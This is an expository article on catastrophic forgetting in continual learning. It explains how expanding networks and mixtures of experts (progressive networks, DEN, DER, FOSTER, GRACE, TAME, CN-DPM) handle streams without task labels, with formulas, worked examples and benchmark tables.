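# Expanding networks and mixtures of experts against catastrophic forgetting when task labels are missing

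## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what does it mean to learn without task labels?

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of a neural network's earlier abilities when it trains on new data. A network that learns to recognize zeros and ones, and then trains only on twos and threes, usually can no longer recognize zeros and ones. This is the main obstacle in continual learning, where data arrive over time, their distribution changes, and the learner no longer has full access to earlier data. One family of methods adds new parameters for new data, often as separate modules called experts, and sends each input to the experts that suit it. This is fairly easy when every example has a task label, which identifies the body of data it belongs to. Without task labels, the system has to determine when to add an expert and which one to use.

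### Why new training damages old skills

An ordinary network uses the same parameters for everything it learns. Training on new data moves those parameters $\theta$ in small steps against the gradient of the new loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, each step changes the loss on the old data by $-\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$. The old loss therefore falls if the two gradients point roughly the same way and rises if they oppose each other. Because training no longer includes the old data, nothing pushes the old loss back down after it rises.

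Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the damage might be mild because the many small updates might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Three years later, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the "ones" addition facts (1 + 1, 2 + 1 and so on) and then the "twos". One round of training on the twos spoiled its answers to the ones.

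The usual demonstration today is Split-MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and the split version presents them as five pairs in turn, from 0 and 1 to 8 and 9. In *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, which introduced an expanding model called CN-DPM, Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020) trained a plain network on this sequence once as a baseline. It finished with 19.43% accuracy over all ten digits, about what a network would score if it classified 8s and 9s correctly and labelled every other digit as an 8 or a 9. The same network reached 96.18% after a single pass over the same images in shuffled order, and 98.63% with up to 100 passes and other standard training aids. The network therefore has enough capacity for all ten digits, and the order of the data alone lowered its single-pass accuracy by about 77 percentage points.

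Large pre-trained models forget too. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training a Qwen3 language model on medical exam questions lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 32.5 points to 44.1%. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested the gradient explanation directly. After language models learned new facts, most of the previously mastered questions they forgot were those whose gradients most strongly opposed the gradients of the new material.

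Opposed gradients may not fully explain forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze parts of language models in turn and traced forgetting to the output embeddings (the vectors with which a model scores each possible next token) of tokens that rarely occur in the new text. These tokens still count as wrong answers in every prediction, so their embeddings receive small gradients, which Adam, the usual optimiser, can rescale into sizeable steps. Raising one constant in Adam, for the output layer only, removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations. Any method that adds experts to a language model should have to beat this simple fix, at least where the new text leaves much of the vocabulary unused.

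### Three families of remedy

Fixing all of a network's weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. Researchers call the ability to retain old knowledge stability and the ability to learn new knowledge plasticity. Most remedies for forgetting improve one by giving up some of the other.

Regularisation keeps a single set of parameters and penalises changes to the ones that mattered before. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds the loss term $\sum_j \frac{\lambda}{2} F_j (\theta_j - \theta^*_j)^2$ (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*). $\theta^*_j$ is the value of parameter $\theta_j$ after the previous task, $F_j$ estimates how important it was, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old data into the new training. Expansion adds parameters for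 new data and protects the existing ones, so later training cannot overwrite them.

### What the network must answer at test time

How well a remedy works depends heavily on what the network must decide after training. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios and tests each on Split-MNIST. In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task label with each image, so it only has to choose between two digits, such as 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, it gets no task label, but the possible answers, such as "even" and "odd", are the same in every task. In class-incremental learning, new classes arrive in groups, and the network must eventually choose among all ten digits without a task label.

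| Scenario | What the network maps to what | Plain training in sequence | Elastic weight consolidation | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | image and task label → digit within the pair | 84.32% | 99.06% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | image → one of two answers common to all pairs | 60.13% | 63.03% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | image → one of ten digits | 19.89% | 20.64% | 98.17% |

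Guessing yields 50% in the first two rows, so 60% is a poor result. Elastic weight consolidation looks almost perfect or almost useless on the same images depending on the scenario, so a score can mislead if the scenario isn't reported. Task-incremental scores also have a demanding baseline. Five small separate networks, which split the parameter budget between them, scored 99.57%, and forgetting was impossible because each network learned only one pair. With a label at test time, a system of experts has therefore already solved forgetting, and the interesting question is whether it can save parameters or carry knowledge from one task to another.

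Class-incremental learning is harder because it demands comparisons that the training never offered. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, gives the example of a learner that first separates 1 from 2 and later 7 from 8. At the end it must also tell a 1 from a 7, two similar shapes that it never saw side by side. When each class belongs to only one task, the problem splits into two factors:

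$$p(y \mid x) = p(k \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, k)$$

The first factor is the probability that $x$ comes from task $k$, which a task label would have supplied. The second is the probability of class $y$ given input $x$ and the right task $k$, which an expert can preserve if later training doesn't change it.

### What the learner is told during training

The three scenarios specify what information the network has at test time but not during training, and writers make different assumptions about training. Mai and colleagues list task labels as unavailable in domain-incremental learning, whereas *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* describes them as available in training. It helps to describe each degree of missing information separately.

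| Setting | Task labels in training | Task boundaries in training | Task labels at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels throughout | yes | yes | yes |
| Label-free inference | usually | yes | no |
| Task-free training, abrupt shifts | no | exist, but unannounced | no |
| Task-free training, gradual shifts | no | no sharp ones exist | no |

Many methods need to know when each task ends, even if they do not need task labels, because they then perform an operation such as estimating parameter importance or freezing an expert. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2018) was the first work to extend such methods to a stream with unknown boundaries. In a more recent definition, from *LargeMonitor* (2026), the data distribution shifts abruptly or gradually at times unknown to the learner, there are no task identifiers in training or at test time, and the learner sees each example only once. The last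 condition is what "online" usually means, and it is a separate restriction, since an online stream can still have announced tasks.

A gradual shift is usually modeled by drawing each example from a mixture of underlying tasks, $\sum_t \pi_t \mathcal{D}_t$, where $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data distribution of task $t$ and the probabilities $\pi_t$ change over time. Lee and colleagues built such a stream, Fuzzy Split-MNIST, in which the share of the next pair of digits rises linearly during a transition stage. Their plain network scored 28.41% on it, against 19.43% on the version with sharp boundaries, probably because the overlap acts as a little incidental replay. Blurred boundaries make task changes harder to detect, but they do not necessarily worsen forgetting.

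A stream without task labels can still reveal when the task changes. If each task has its own classes, the first "2" after thousands of 0s and 1s shows that a new task has begun. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, call this the "labels trick" and do not count such a setup as free of task information. By that standard, ordinary Split-MNIST, with a separate label for each of the ten digits, is never a fully task-free test, although a given method may not use this information.

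The term "task-agnostic" obscures most of these differences. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues list four meanings: task identity is unknown in testing, task identity is unknown in training, task switches are not announced, or there is no discrete set of tasks at all. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning*, use the term for inference without task labels, although the identity of each task is known in training. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) uses it the same way, and gives each task in turn its own expert and its own part of the router. Zhu, Majzoubi and colleagues (2022), in *TAME*, reserve the term for systems that have no task identities at either stage, and they object that an earlier method, iTAML, was called task-agnostic even though it used task labels in training. A reader therefore has to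 check what information was withheld from the learner in each experiment, and when.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts combines the outputs of several networks, or of several modules inside one network, with weights that depend on the input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\, E_k(x), \qquad g_k(x) = \frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j(x)}}$$

$E_k(x)$ is the output of expert $k$. The router, or gate, computes a score $s_k(x)$ for each expert, most often with a single linear layer. The softmax function on the right turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

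Suppose three experts each estimate the probability that an image shows a 7. Their estimates are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and the router gives the experts scores of 2, 1 and −1. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the mixture's estimate is about 0.70. Large models normally add top-k selection, which runs only the k highest-scoring experts. With k = 2, the third expert drops out. If the model selects experts before applying softmax, the other two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the estimate becomes 0.71. If it applies softmax first, their weights stay at 0.71 and 0.26, so they don't sum to one unless the designer rescales them. Mu and Lin (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* that both orders are in use.

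Now suppose later training raises the second expert's score for this image from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else. The weights of the full mixture become 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01, and the estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.39. Every expert is as good as before, but the system has in effect forgotten the image. This change in how old inputs are routed is called routing drift, and because of it, protecting the experts alone does not prevent forgetting.

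In ordinary large language models, experts give the model more capacity for the same computation. They usually replace one kind of layer, the router chooses among them for each token, and they all train together on mixed data. In continual learning, the aim is to keep different bodies of data separate, so experts may be added one after another, and each may be a complete network.

### Backbones, adapters and frozen parameters

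Adding a complete new network for every task is practical for small digit images but hardly so for a model with billions of parameters. Recent systems therefore start from a backbone, which is a large and usually pre-trained network. They freeze the backbone, so training no longer updates its parameters, and instead train adapters, which are small modules attached to it. *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes this as one of two main approaches to task-free learning. The other uses models that expand their structure as the data change.

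The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times d$ as it is and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times d$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. For $d = 4096$ and $r = 8$ the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *Beyond Routing Saturation* (2026) shows how such adapters become experts. For an input $x$ that reaches the layer as the vector $z$, the layer's output is

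$$h = W z + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \alpha_k(x)\, B_k A_k z$$

with one adapter per task and router weights $\alpha_k(x)$ that sum to one. While task $k$ is under way, only $A_k$ and $B_k$ change, and the backbone and all earlier adapters stay frozen. At test time the router has to infer the weights from the input.

A frozen backbone does not prevent forgetting by itself. If every task updates the same adapter, the tasks share its weights, and Kang and colleagues point out that naive use of adapters in continual learning still leads to severe forgetting. Keeping the adapters separate and then selecting the right one protects against forgetting.

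### How experiments measure success

Let $a_{i,j}$ be the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$, out of $T$ tasks in all. Average final accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} a_{T,j}$. Forgetting compares the best accuracy that the model ever had on a task with what remains:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

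A task whose accuracy falls from 98% to 60% contributes 38 points of forgetting. Many papers instead report backward transfer, the mean of $a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}$, which compares each task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after it was learned. If no task improves later, backward transfer is the negative of forgetting.

Evaluating a model requires both its average accuracy and its forgetting score. Suppose model A ends training with 0% accuracy on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second, while model B ends with the reverse. Both average 50%, but A has forgotten the first task and B has failed to learn the second. B's forgetting score is zero even though it learned nothing new, so a low forgetting score means little without the accuracy.

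The third measure is the parameter count, which determines whether a comparison is fair when models grow. A full count includes the router and any auxiliary networks as well as the experts. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, methods that learned a generative model of the data used up to three times as many parameters as the others. The count is ambiguous for mixtures of experts, because a system can store far more parameters than it uses on any one input. For example, the language model Mixtral 8×7B stores 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token.

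## How does a network that grows with each task avoid forgetting?

The first networks to freeze old parameters and add new ones were trained with the start of each task marked, and most also needed the task label at test time. Label-free methods took most of their components from these earlier networks.

### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task a complete network of its own, which they called a column. Once the first column has learned its task, its parameters stay frozen and a second column starts from random weights. The new column can also read what the old one computes, through lateral connections. Layer $i$ of column $k$ produces

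$$z_{k,i} = f\Big(A_{k,i}\, z_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} B_{k,j,i}\, z_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

where $z_{j,i-1}$ is the output of the layer below in column $j$, $A_{k,i}$ holds the column's own weights, $B_{k,j,i}$ holds the lateral weights from column $j$, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. Because $j$ is always smaller than $k$, information flows only from old columns to new ones. Column 1 therefore computes exactly the same function after ten tasks as it did after one.

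The number of weights in the lateral connections grows quadratically with the number of columns. If every layer has $n$ units, then in each layer above the first, a column needs one $n \times n$ matrix for its own weights and another for each earlier column. With $K$ columns, each of these layers needs $K$ matrices for the columns' own weights and $K(K-1)/2$ for the lateral connections, for a total of $K(K+1)/2$.

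| Columns | Lateral matrices per layer | All matrices per layer | Same number of separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 10 |

Doubling the number of tasks from five to ten multiplies the lateral weights by 4.5. Rusu and colleagues passed the lateral signals through a small network that projects them down to the width of one layer. In fully connected layers, this doesn't change the growth, because the projection still needs a block of weights for every earlier column. The paper's appendix describes the growth as quadratic. The experiments stopped at four columns, so they didn't test how severe the growth becomes with more tasks.

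Since old columns could not forget, the experiments measured whether they helped with new tasks. Agents learned variants of Pong, other Atari games and tasks in 3D mazes. Each score was the area under the learning curve, as a percentage of the area for a single column trained only on the target game. Two-column networks averaged 209% on the Pong variants, 132% on Atari and 491% in the mazes. Fine-tuning a whole pre-trained network, which overwrites the old skill, averaged 181%, 133% and 235%. The medians were much closer, at 169% against 160% for Pong, 112% against 110% for Atari and 115% against 112% for the mazes, so the advantage over fine-tuning came mostly from a few games with very large gains. When the frozen first column had random weights instead, the averages were only 134%, 96% and 185%, so the old features contributed to the gains beyond the effect of the extra parameters.

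Rusu and colleagues named two limitations. The first is that the network grows with every task, although each added column used a smaller share of its capacity, which suggests that much of that capacity could be removed. PackNet, a later method, avoids growth by pruning a network of fixed size to make room for the next task. The second limitation is that choosing a column at test time requires the task label. Expert Gate was an early attempt to make that choice from the input.

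### Adding units only when the old ones fall short

A fixed-size column is wasteful if the new task resembles an old one. The Dynamically Expandable Network, or DEN, of Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, first tries to reuse what the network already has and adds individual units where that fails. It learns the first task with an L1 penalty (the sum of the absolute weights), which drives many weights to exactly zero and leaves each unit connected to only a few units below it. For every later task it goes through the following steps:

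1. **Find the relevant units.** DEN adds an output unit for the new task and connects it to the top hidden layer, again with an L1 penalty and with all other weights fixed. It then follows the non-zero connections downwards from the units that this output uses, and so marks out a subnetwork.
2. **Retrain that subnetwork.** The rest of the network does not change.
3. **Check the loss.** If the loss on the new task is still above a threshold $\tau$, DEN adds $k$ new units to every layer and trains them. If the loss is below $\tau$, it adds none.
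4. **Remove the new units that do not help.** A group-sparsity penalty, described below, sets all the incoming weights of a superfluous unit to zero, and DEN deletes the unit.
5. **Split units that have drifted.** DEN trains the weights on the new task with a penalty on their squared distance from their old values. It then measures how far the incoming weights of each unit $i$ have moved, $\rho_i = \lVert w_i^{t} - w_i^{t-1} \rVert_2$. Where $\rho_i$ exceeds a second threshold $\sigma$, it duplicates the unit, so that the old and the new task can each have the feature they need, and trains once more.
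6. **Stamp the new units with the number of the task.** At test time, task $t$ uses only units with a stamp of $t$ or lower, so units that arrive later cannot disturb it.

The penalty in step 4 is $\gamma \sum_g \lVert W_g \rVert_2$, where each group $W_g$ contains the incoming weights of one new unit. Its gradient doesn't weaken as a unit's weights shrink toward zero. For a unit with incoming weights of 0.3 and 0.4, the gradient is $\gamma(0.6, 0.8)$, and it is the same once the weights have shrunk to 0.03 and 0.04. The gradient of a squared penalty would have fallen to a tenth of its original size. A unit remains only if it reduces the loss enough to offset this constant gradient. Otherwise, all its incoming weights reach zero together. The designer sets the maximum number of new units, $k$, and the data determine how many remain.

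Yoon and colleagues tested DEN on ten tasks using rotated, noisy digits, ten using CIFAR-100 (60,000 small colour images in 100 classes) and 50 using animal photographs. It performed as well as separate networks for each task while using 18.0%, 60.3% and 11.9% as many parameters. It also outperformed the team's own implementation of progressive networks on all three sets of tasks. On the digits, a version without the stamps got slightly worse at old tasks over time, while the full method showed no noticeable decline.

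That stability is an empirical result, because DEN does not fully freeze anything. Step 2 changes old weights, and a unit that drifts by less than $\sigma$ keeps its new values for the old tasks too. The tests were also fairly lenient. In each digit task, the network decided whether an image showed one given digit or any other, and each CIFAR-100 task consisted of ten such yes-or-no decisions, so the network never had to pick one class from all those it had learned. The stamps require the task label at test time, and the loss check in step 3 can run only once a new task is known to have begun. Zhu and colleagues therefore classify both DEN and progressive networks as methods that depend on task identities.

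### Joining the features instead of choosing a column

Dynamically Expandable Representation, or DER, removes the need for a label at test time. Yan, Xie and He (2021), in *DER*, also add a network for each group of classes and freeze the old ones, but they never select among them. Every network acts as a feature extractor $F_k$, which turns an image into a vector, and a single linear classifier receives all the vectors joined end to end. Its scores for the classes are

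$$W^\top [F_1(x); F_2(x); \dots; F_t(x)] = \sum_{k=1}^{t} W_k^\top F_k(x)$$

where $W_k$ is the block of classifier weights that belongs to extractor $k$. Each extractor in effect votes on every class, including classes that arrived after it was frozen. This resembles a mixture of experts without a router, since the weights on the votes are the same for all inputs.

Each step has two stages. In the first, a new extractor starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on the new classes together with a small replay buffer, 2,000 images in most of the experiments. The main loss is the ordinary classification error over all classes so far. An auxiliary classifier uses only the new extractor's features to sort images into the new classes plus one category for all old classes. Without this classifier, the new extractor could learn features that separate the new classes from each other but not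 from the old ones.

The second stage corrects for the imbalance between old and new classes. At the last of ten steps on CIFAR-100, the 90 old classes share 2,000 stored images, about 22 each, while each new class has 500. A classifier trained on this mixture favours the new classes. DER therefore retrains the classifier from scratch on a subset with the same number of images per class, while keeping all the extractors fixed.

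To limit growth, DER attaches a mask to every channel (the output of one convolutional filter) of the new extractor. The mask value is $m = \sigma(s e)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $e$ is a learned number and $s$ rises during each pass over the data. When $s$ is near zero, all masks are close to 0.5 and every channel contributes. At $s = 100$, a channel with $e = 0.1$ has a mask of 0.99995 and one with $e = -0.1$ has a mask of 0.00005, so each is effectively on or off. An extra loss term measures the share of weights still in use. Since each weight connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next, removing half the channels in every layer removes about three quarters of the weights. After training, DER deletes the channels that are off and freezes the rest.

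Yan and colleagues compared DER on CIFAR-100 with several methods that keep one network of fixed size, using standard ResNet-18 extractors (11.2 million parameters each). The model is tested after each step on all classes seen so far, and the accuracies below are averages over all steps.

| Steps | Best fixed-size method | DER without masks | Mean parameters | DER with masks | Mean parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
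| 5 | 73.10% | 76.80% | 33.6 million | 75.55% | 2.89 million |
| 10 | 69.46% | 75.36% | 61.6 million | 74.64% | 4.96 million |
| 20 | 67.33% | 74.09% | 117.6 million | 73.98% | 7.21 million |
| 50 | 64.32% | 72.41% | 285.6 million | 72.05% | 10.15 million |

The masks removed 96% of the parameters in the 50-step run and lowered the score by less than half a point. The parameter counts are also averages over the steps, so they don't give the model's final size. Without masks, the 50-step model ends with 50 extractors and about 560 million parameters, roughly twice the number in the table.

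Most of the gain came from the expansion, which raised final accuracy from 40.81% to 63.07% in the ten-step setting. The auxiliary loss added another 2.3 points. The advantage over the best fixed-size method was smaller on ImageNet-1000, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After ten steps, the expanding network reached 58.62% accuracy there, compared with 55.6% for the fixed-size method.

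All the extractors must run on every image. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) lists this and the need to store raw images among DER's main drawbacks. With masks, the delay can be small. Yan and colleagues measured 1.07 milliseconds per image on ImageNet, compared with 0.99 for a fixed-size method.

### Expansion followed by compression

FOSTER (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) expands in the same way but then shrinks back to one network after every step. The expansion borrows from gradient boosting, in which each new model learns to correct the errors of the previous ones. The old model stays frozen, while the new extractor adds a correction to the old model's scores for the old classes and is the only source of scores for the new ones. FOSTER also trains the new extractor to distinguish all the classes by itself, including the old ones, whereas DER treats all the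 old classes as one.

Knowledge distillation then compresses the two-part model, the teacher, into a single new network, the student. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on the new data and the replay buffer, with more weight on classes that have few examples. It then replaces both parts, so the model never holds more than two extractors and ends every step with one.

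Wang and colleagues argued that old extractors can harm the learning of new classes because they were not trained on those classes. Their own supplementary test gives this little support, since accuracy was slightly higher when they let the old features contribute to the new classes' scores than when they blocked that contribution.

FOSTER's published results look better than DER's, with far fewer parameters. Its average accuracy over ten steps on CIFAR-100 was 72.90%, against 69.74% for DER, and on ImageNet-1000 it was 68.34% against 66.73%. However, FOSTER trained with AutoAugment, which applies strong distortions to the training images, and the DER figure for ImageNet-1000 is identical to the one Yan and colleagues published from their own training set-up. The image distortions may therefore explain as much of the difference in accuracy as the methods do.

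Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Assess, Compress*, ran both again with the same image distortions for every method, and the order reversed. They also tested their own method, GRACE, which compresses only some of the time. The table gives the final size and accuracy on CIFAR-100, with a small extractor of 0.46 million parameters and 2,000 stored images.

| Method | Parameters, 10 steps | Final accuracy | Parameters, 20 steps | Final accuracy |
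|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 0.46 million | 40.05% | 0.46 million | 37.25% |
| FOSTER | 0.46 million | 54.15% | 0.46 million | 47.72% |
| DER without masks | 4.60 million | 60.47% | 9.20 million | 56.89% |
| GRACE | 2.30 million | 60.80% | 4.60 million | 57.39% |

FOSTER trailed DER by about 6 points after ten steps and 9 after twenty. On 100 ImageNet classes learned in twenty steps, the gap was 13 points. Each compression seems to lose a little, which matters more in longer sequences.

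GRACE trains a new extractor for each task, as DER does, and then checks whether the most recent unfrozen extractor has spare capacity. It measures this by the effective rank of that extractor's features, roughly the number of independent directions they use. If the rank is above a threshold, GRACE keeps the new extractor and permanently freezes the older one. Otherwise it merges the two by distillation. Each merge lowers the threshold, which makes a long run of merges less likely. After 26 steps, GRACE had 3.22 million parameters to DER's 11.96 million, and its final accuracy was 0.86 points lower than DER's.

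This saving is less impressive than it looks because the DER in these tests keeps all its extractors at full size. Yan and colleagues reported that DER with channel masks and the same small extractor averaged 68.82% accuracy over twenty steps, with a mean of 0.45 million parameters. GRACE averaged 69.81% and ended with 4.60 million parameters. The training set-ups differ and a mean is lower than a final size, but DER with masks is probably still the smaller model. A fair test would compare GRACE with DER using its masks.

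In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how the two extractors were merged. When the student only copied the teacher's outputs, final accuracy after ten steps was 38.41%. It reached 60.80% only when the student also started from a weighted average of the two extractors and learned to reproduce their internal features.

Other recent work keeps DER's basic plan but changes what it adds. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) still uses DER's frozen extractors and both of its classification losses. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) trains a shared set of base layers on a large first group of classes, freezes them, and adds only a light layer for each later task. MEMO had earlier duplicated only the deepest layers. The smallest additions are adapters on a pre-trained backbone.

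### What freezing protects

If a column's output depends only on its own parameters and those of earlier columns, freezing all of these parameters guarantees that its output for a given input never changes. In progressive networks this guarantee covers the final output, but in DER it covers only the features. DER retrains its classifier from scratch at every step, so an old image can receive a different label even though the old extractors still produce the same features for it. FOSTER replaces its network at each step, so it loses the guarantee and relies on distillation and stored images instead.

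Even perfectly preserved features may not distinguish classes that the network never trained on together. *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one task contains red apples and green pears, and the next contains red berries and green grapes. Colour is enough to solve each task, so the feature extractor for each may learn little else. If so, the system can only guess whether a red fruit is an apple or a berry, even though neither extractor has forgotten anything. Stored images of apples and pears help, but there are few of them.

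DER's results give a rough estimate of how much accuracy this loses. In the ten-step test on CIFAR-100, DER with masks averaged 74.64%, compared with 80.41% for a network trained on all the data. When Yan and colleagues retrained DER's final classifier with all the old images instead of the stored few, the average rose to 76.14%. So the shortage of old examples for the classifier explains about 1.5 of the 5.8 missing points, and the masks explain perhaps 0.7. Most of the rest presumably comes from the features, which the extractors learned without seeing enough of the other classes.

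TagFex, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, supports this reading. It trains a separate network, without class labels, to recognise when two altered images come from the same original. This encourages the network to learn shape and texture as well as colour. TagFex passes these richer features on to each new extractor during training and does not need the separate network at test time. With ResNet-18 extractors and ten steps on CIFAR-100, TagFex reached a final accuracy of 68.23%, compared with 64.35% for DER, with the same number of parameters at test time. It also reduced a measure of similarity between the features of different extractors from about 0.35 to 0.2. Without the transfer into the extractor, accuracy fell to 64.45%. Pruning cut the mean size from 61.6 to 11.6 million parameters and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but Zheng and colleagues still name growth as the method's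 limitation.

A system that keeps its columns separate must still choose the right one when there is no task label, and freezing the columns does not help it choose. How much this matters depends on the tasks. In *MILE*, Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster (2026) trained one frozen LoRA expert for each of five driving conditions: clear day, fog, rain, snow and night. The model labeled every pixel of a street scene and was scored on the average overlap between its regions and the true ones. It scored 64.42 when given the correct expert and 64.14 when it had to infer the expert from the image. Scores for day and night did not drop, while the score for snow dropped the most, by about one point. However, all five conditions share the same 19 classes, so a wrong expert can still give a right answer. This is not possible in class-incremental learning if the chosen expert never learned the correct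 class.

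## How can a learner tell that new data need a new expert?

Progressive networks and DER add parameters when a label marks the start of a new task. Task-free training has no such labels, so the learner has to rely on other signs. Its loss may jump, every expert may assign the new examples a low probability, or recent data may lie far from what the experts learned. The most fully described rules for adding experts date from 2018 to 2023, before most of the field moved to large pre-trained models. Recent systems use the same signals or, surprisingly often, avoid having to decide when to add an expert.

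The first method to handle unannounced task boundaries, published in 2018, monitored the loss. As Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues explain in *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (2021), it treated a peak as a change in the data and a plateau as a sign that the network had settled, and it re-estimated the importance of parameters only on plateaus. That network had a fixed size. CURL, a model that learns without class labels, could instead grow by setting aside the examples it represented poorly and adding a component once it had collected enough of them.

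### A jump in the loss

TAME, the system of Zhu and colleagues, trains one expert at a time, called the active expert. For each batch it goes through these steps:

1. It updates a running average of the active expert's loss, $\bar L \leftarrow \beta L + (1-\beta)\bar L$, where $L$ is the loss on the new batch and $\beta = 0.2$.
2. It computes a threshold for that expert, the mean plus three standard deviations of the losses in a window of 100.
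3. If the running average is below the threshold, the active expert trains on the batch.
4. If the average is above the threshold, TAME goes through the other experts in order of creation and activates the first one whose smoothed loss on the batch is under its own threshold.
5. If no expert passes, TAME creates a new one and trains it on the batch.

Suppose the active expert's losses have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which puts the threshold at 0.16. If the first batch of a new task has a loss of 0.70, the running average rises from 0.10 to $0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.22$. This exceeds the threshold, so the search begins. A milder change, with losses of 0.35, would raise the average to 0.15 after the first batch and 0.19 after the second, so TAME would react one batch later, after the old expert had trained on some of the new data.

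The smoothing prevents false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained on each task of Split-CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks of five classes) for 200 passes, or about 4,000 batches. If the losses were normally distributed, as TAME assumes, an unsmoothed loss would exceed three standard deviations by chance about five times per task. With $\beta = 0.2$, smoothing cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third. How much this helps depends on whether the window holds raw or smoothed losses, which is unclear from the published pseudocode. With raw losses, the smoothed loss would have to rise by nine of its own standard deviations to trigger an alarm, so false alarms would practically vanish, but TAME would also miss small shifts.

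The pseudocode has another gap, which affects tasks that return. It updates the running average only for the active expert, so an expert that TAME deactivated at 0.22 keeps that value. When its task comes back with a loss of 0.10, the smoothed value is 0.196, still above 0.16, so a literal implementation would create a duplicate expert. The code used in the experiments presumably handles this differently, because TAME switched back to the existing experts when Zhu and colleagues presented the five tasks of Split-MNIST twice in a row, and also when only the second task returned.

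TAME had plenty of time in these experiments to establish the normal loss. A Split-CIFAR-100 task has 2,500 images, or 20 batches of 128, so the window of 100 batches covers five passes over the data. On a stream that shows each image once, the task would end long before the window filled.

### Examples that no expert finds likely

CN-DPM, the model of Lee and colleagues, decides whether to add an expert for each example instead of each batch. It treats the stream as data from an unknown number of groups and gives each group an expert. Adel notes that missing task boundaries are especially awkward for Bayesian methods with a fixed set of parameters. CN-DPM instead uses a Dirichlet process, a prior over ways of dividing data into groups that doesn't fix their number in advance. After $n$ examples, the prior probability that the next one joins group $k$, which already has $N_k$ members, is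 $N_k/(n+\alpha)$, and the probability that it starts a new group is $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. The next example is therefore more likely to join a large group than a small one, and a larger concentration parameter $\alpha$ makes a new group more likely.

The prior says nothing about what an example looks like, so CN-DPM combines it with two likelihoods. Each expert has a classifier and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code, reconstructs it, and provides an approximate probability density for it. For an image $x$ with class $y$, the responsibility of expert $k$ is

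$$\rho_k \propto N_k\; p(y \mid x; \phi_k^D)\; p(x; \phi_k^G)$$

Here $\phi_k^D$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\phi_k^G$ for those of the VAE. An untrained expert with random parameters $\phi_0$ represents the possibility of a new group:

$$\rho_{\text{new}} \propto \alpha\; p(y \mid x; \phi_0^D)\; p(x; \phi_0^G)$$

Image densities are extremely small, so adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. In the following invented example, one expert has 10,000 examples, $\log\alpha$ is −400, and the untrained classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1.

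| Image | Candidate | Log count or log α | Log class probability | Log density | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | existing expert | 9.2 | −0.1 | −350 | −340.9 |
| Familiar | new expert | −400 | −2.3 | −900 | −1,302.3 |
| Unfamiliar | existing expert | 9.2 | −4.6 | −1,400 | −1,395.4 |
| Unfamiliar | new expert | −400 | −2.3 | −900 | −1,302.3 |

The existing expert takes the familiar image, and the unfamiliar image counts as new. With $\log\alpha = -600$, the new expert's total would be −1,502.3, and the existing expert would take both images. With $\log\alpha = 80$, the new expert's total would be −822.3, and even an oddly written example of a familiar digit, with a log density of −850, would count as new.

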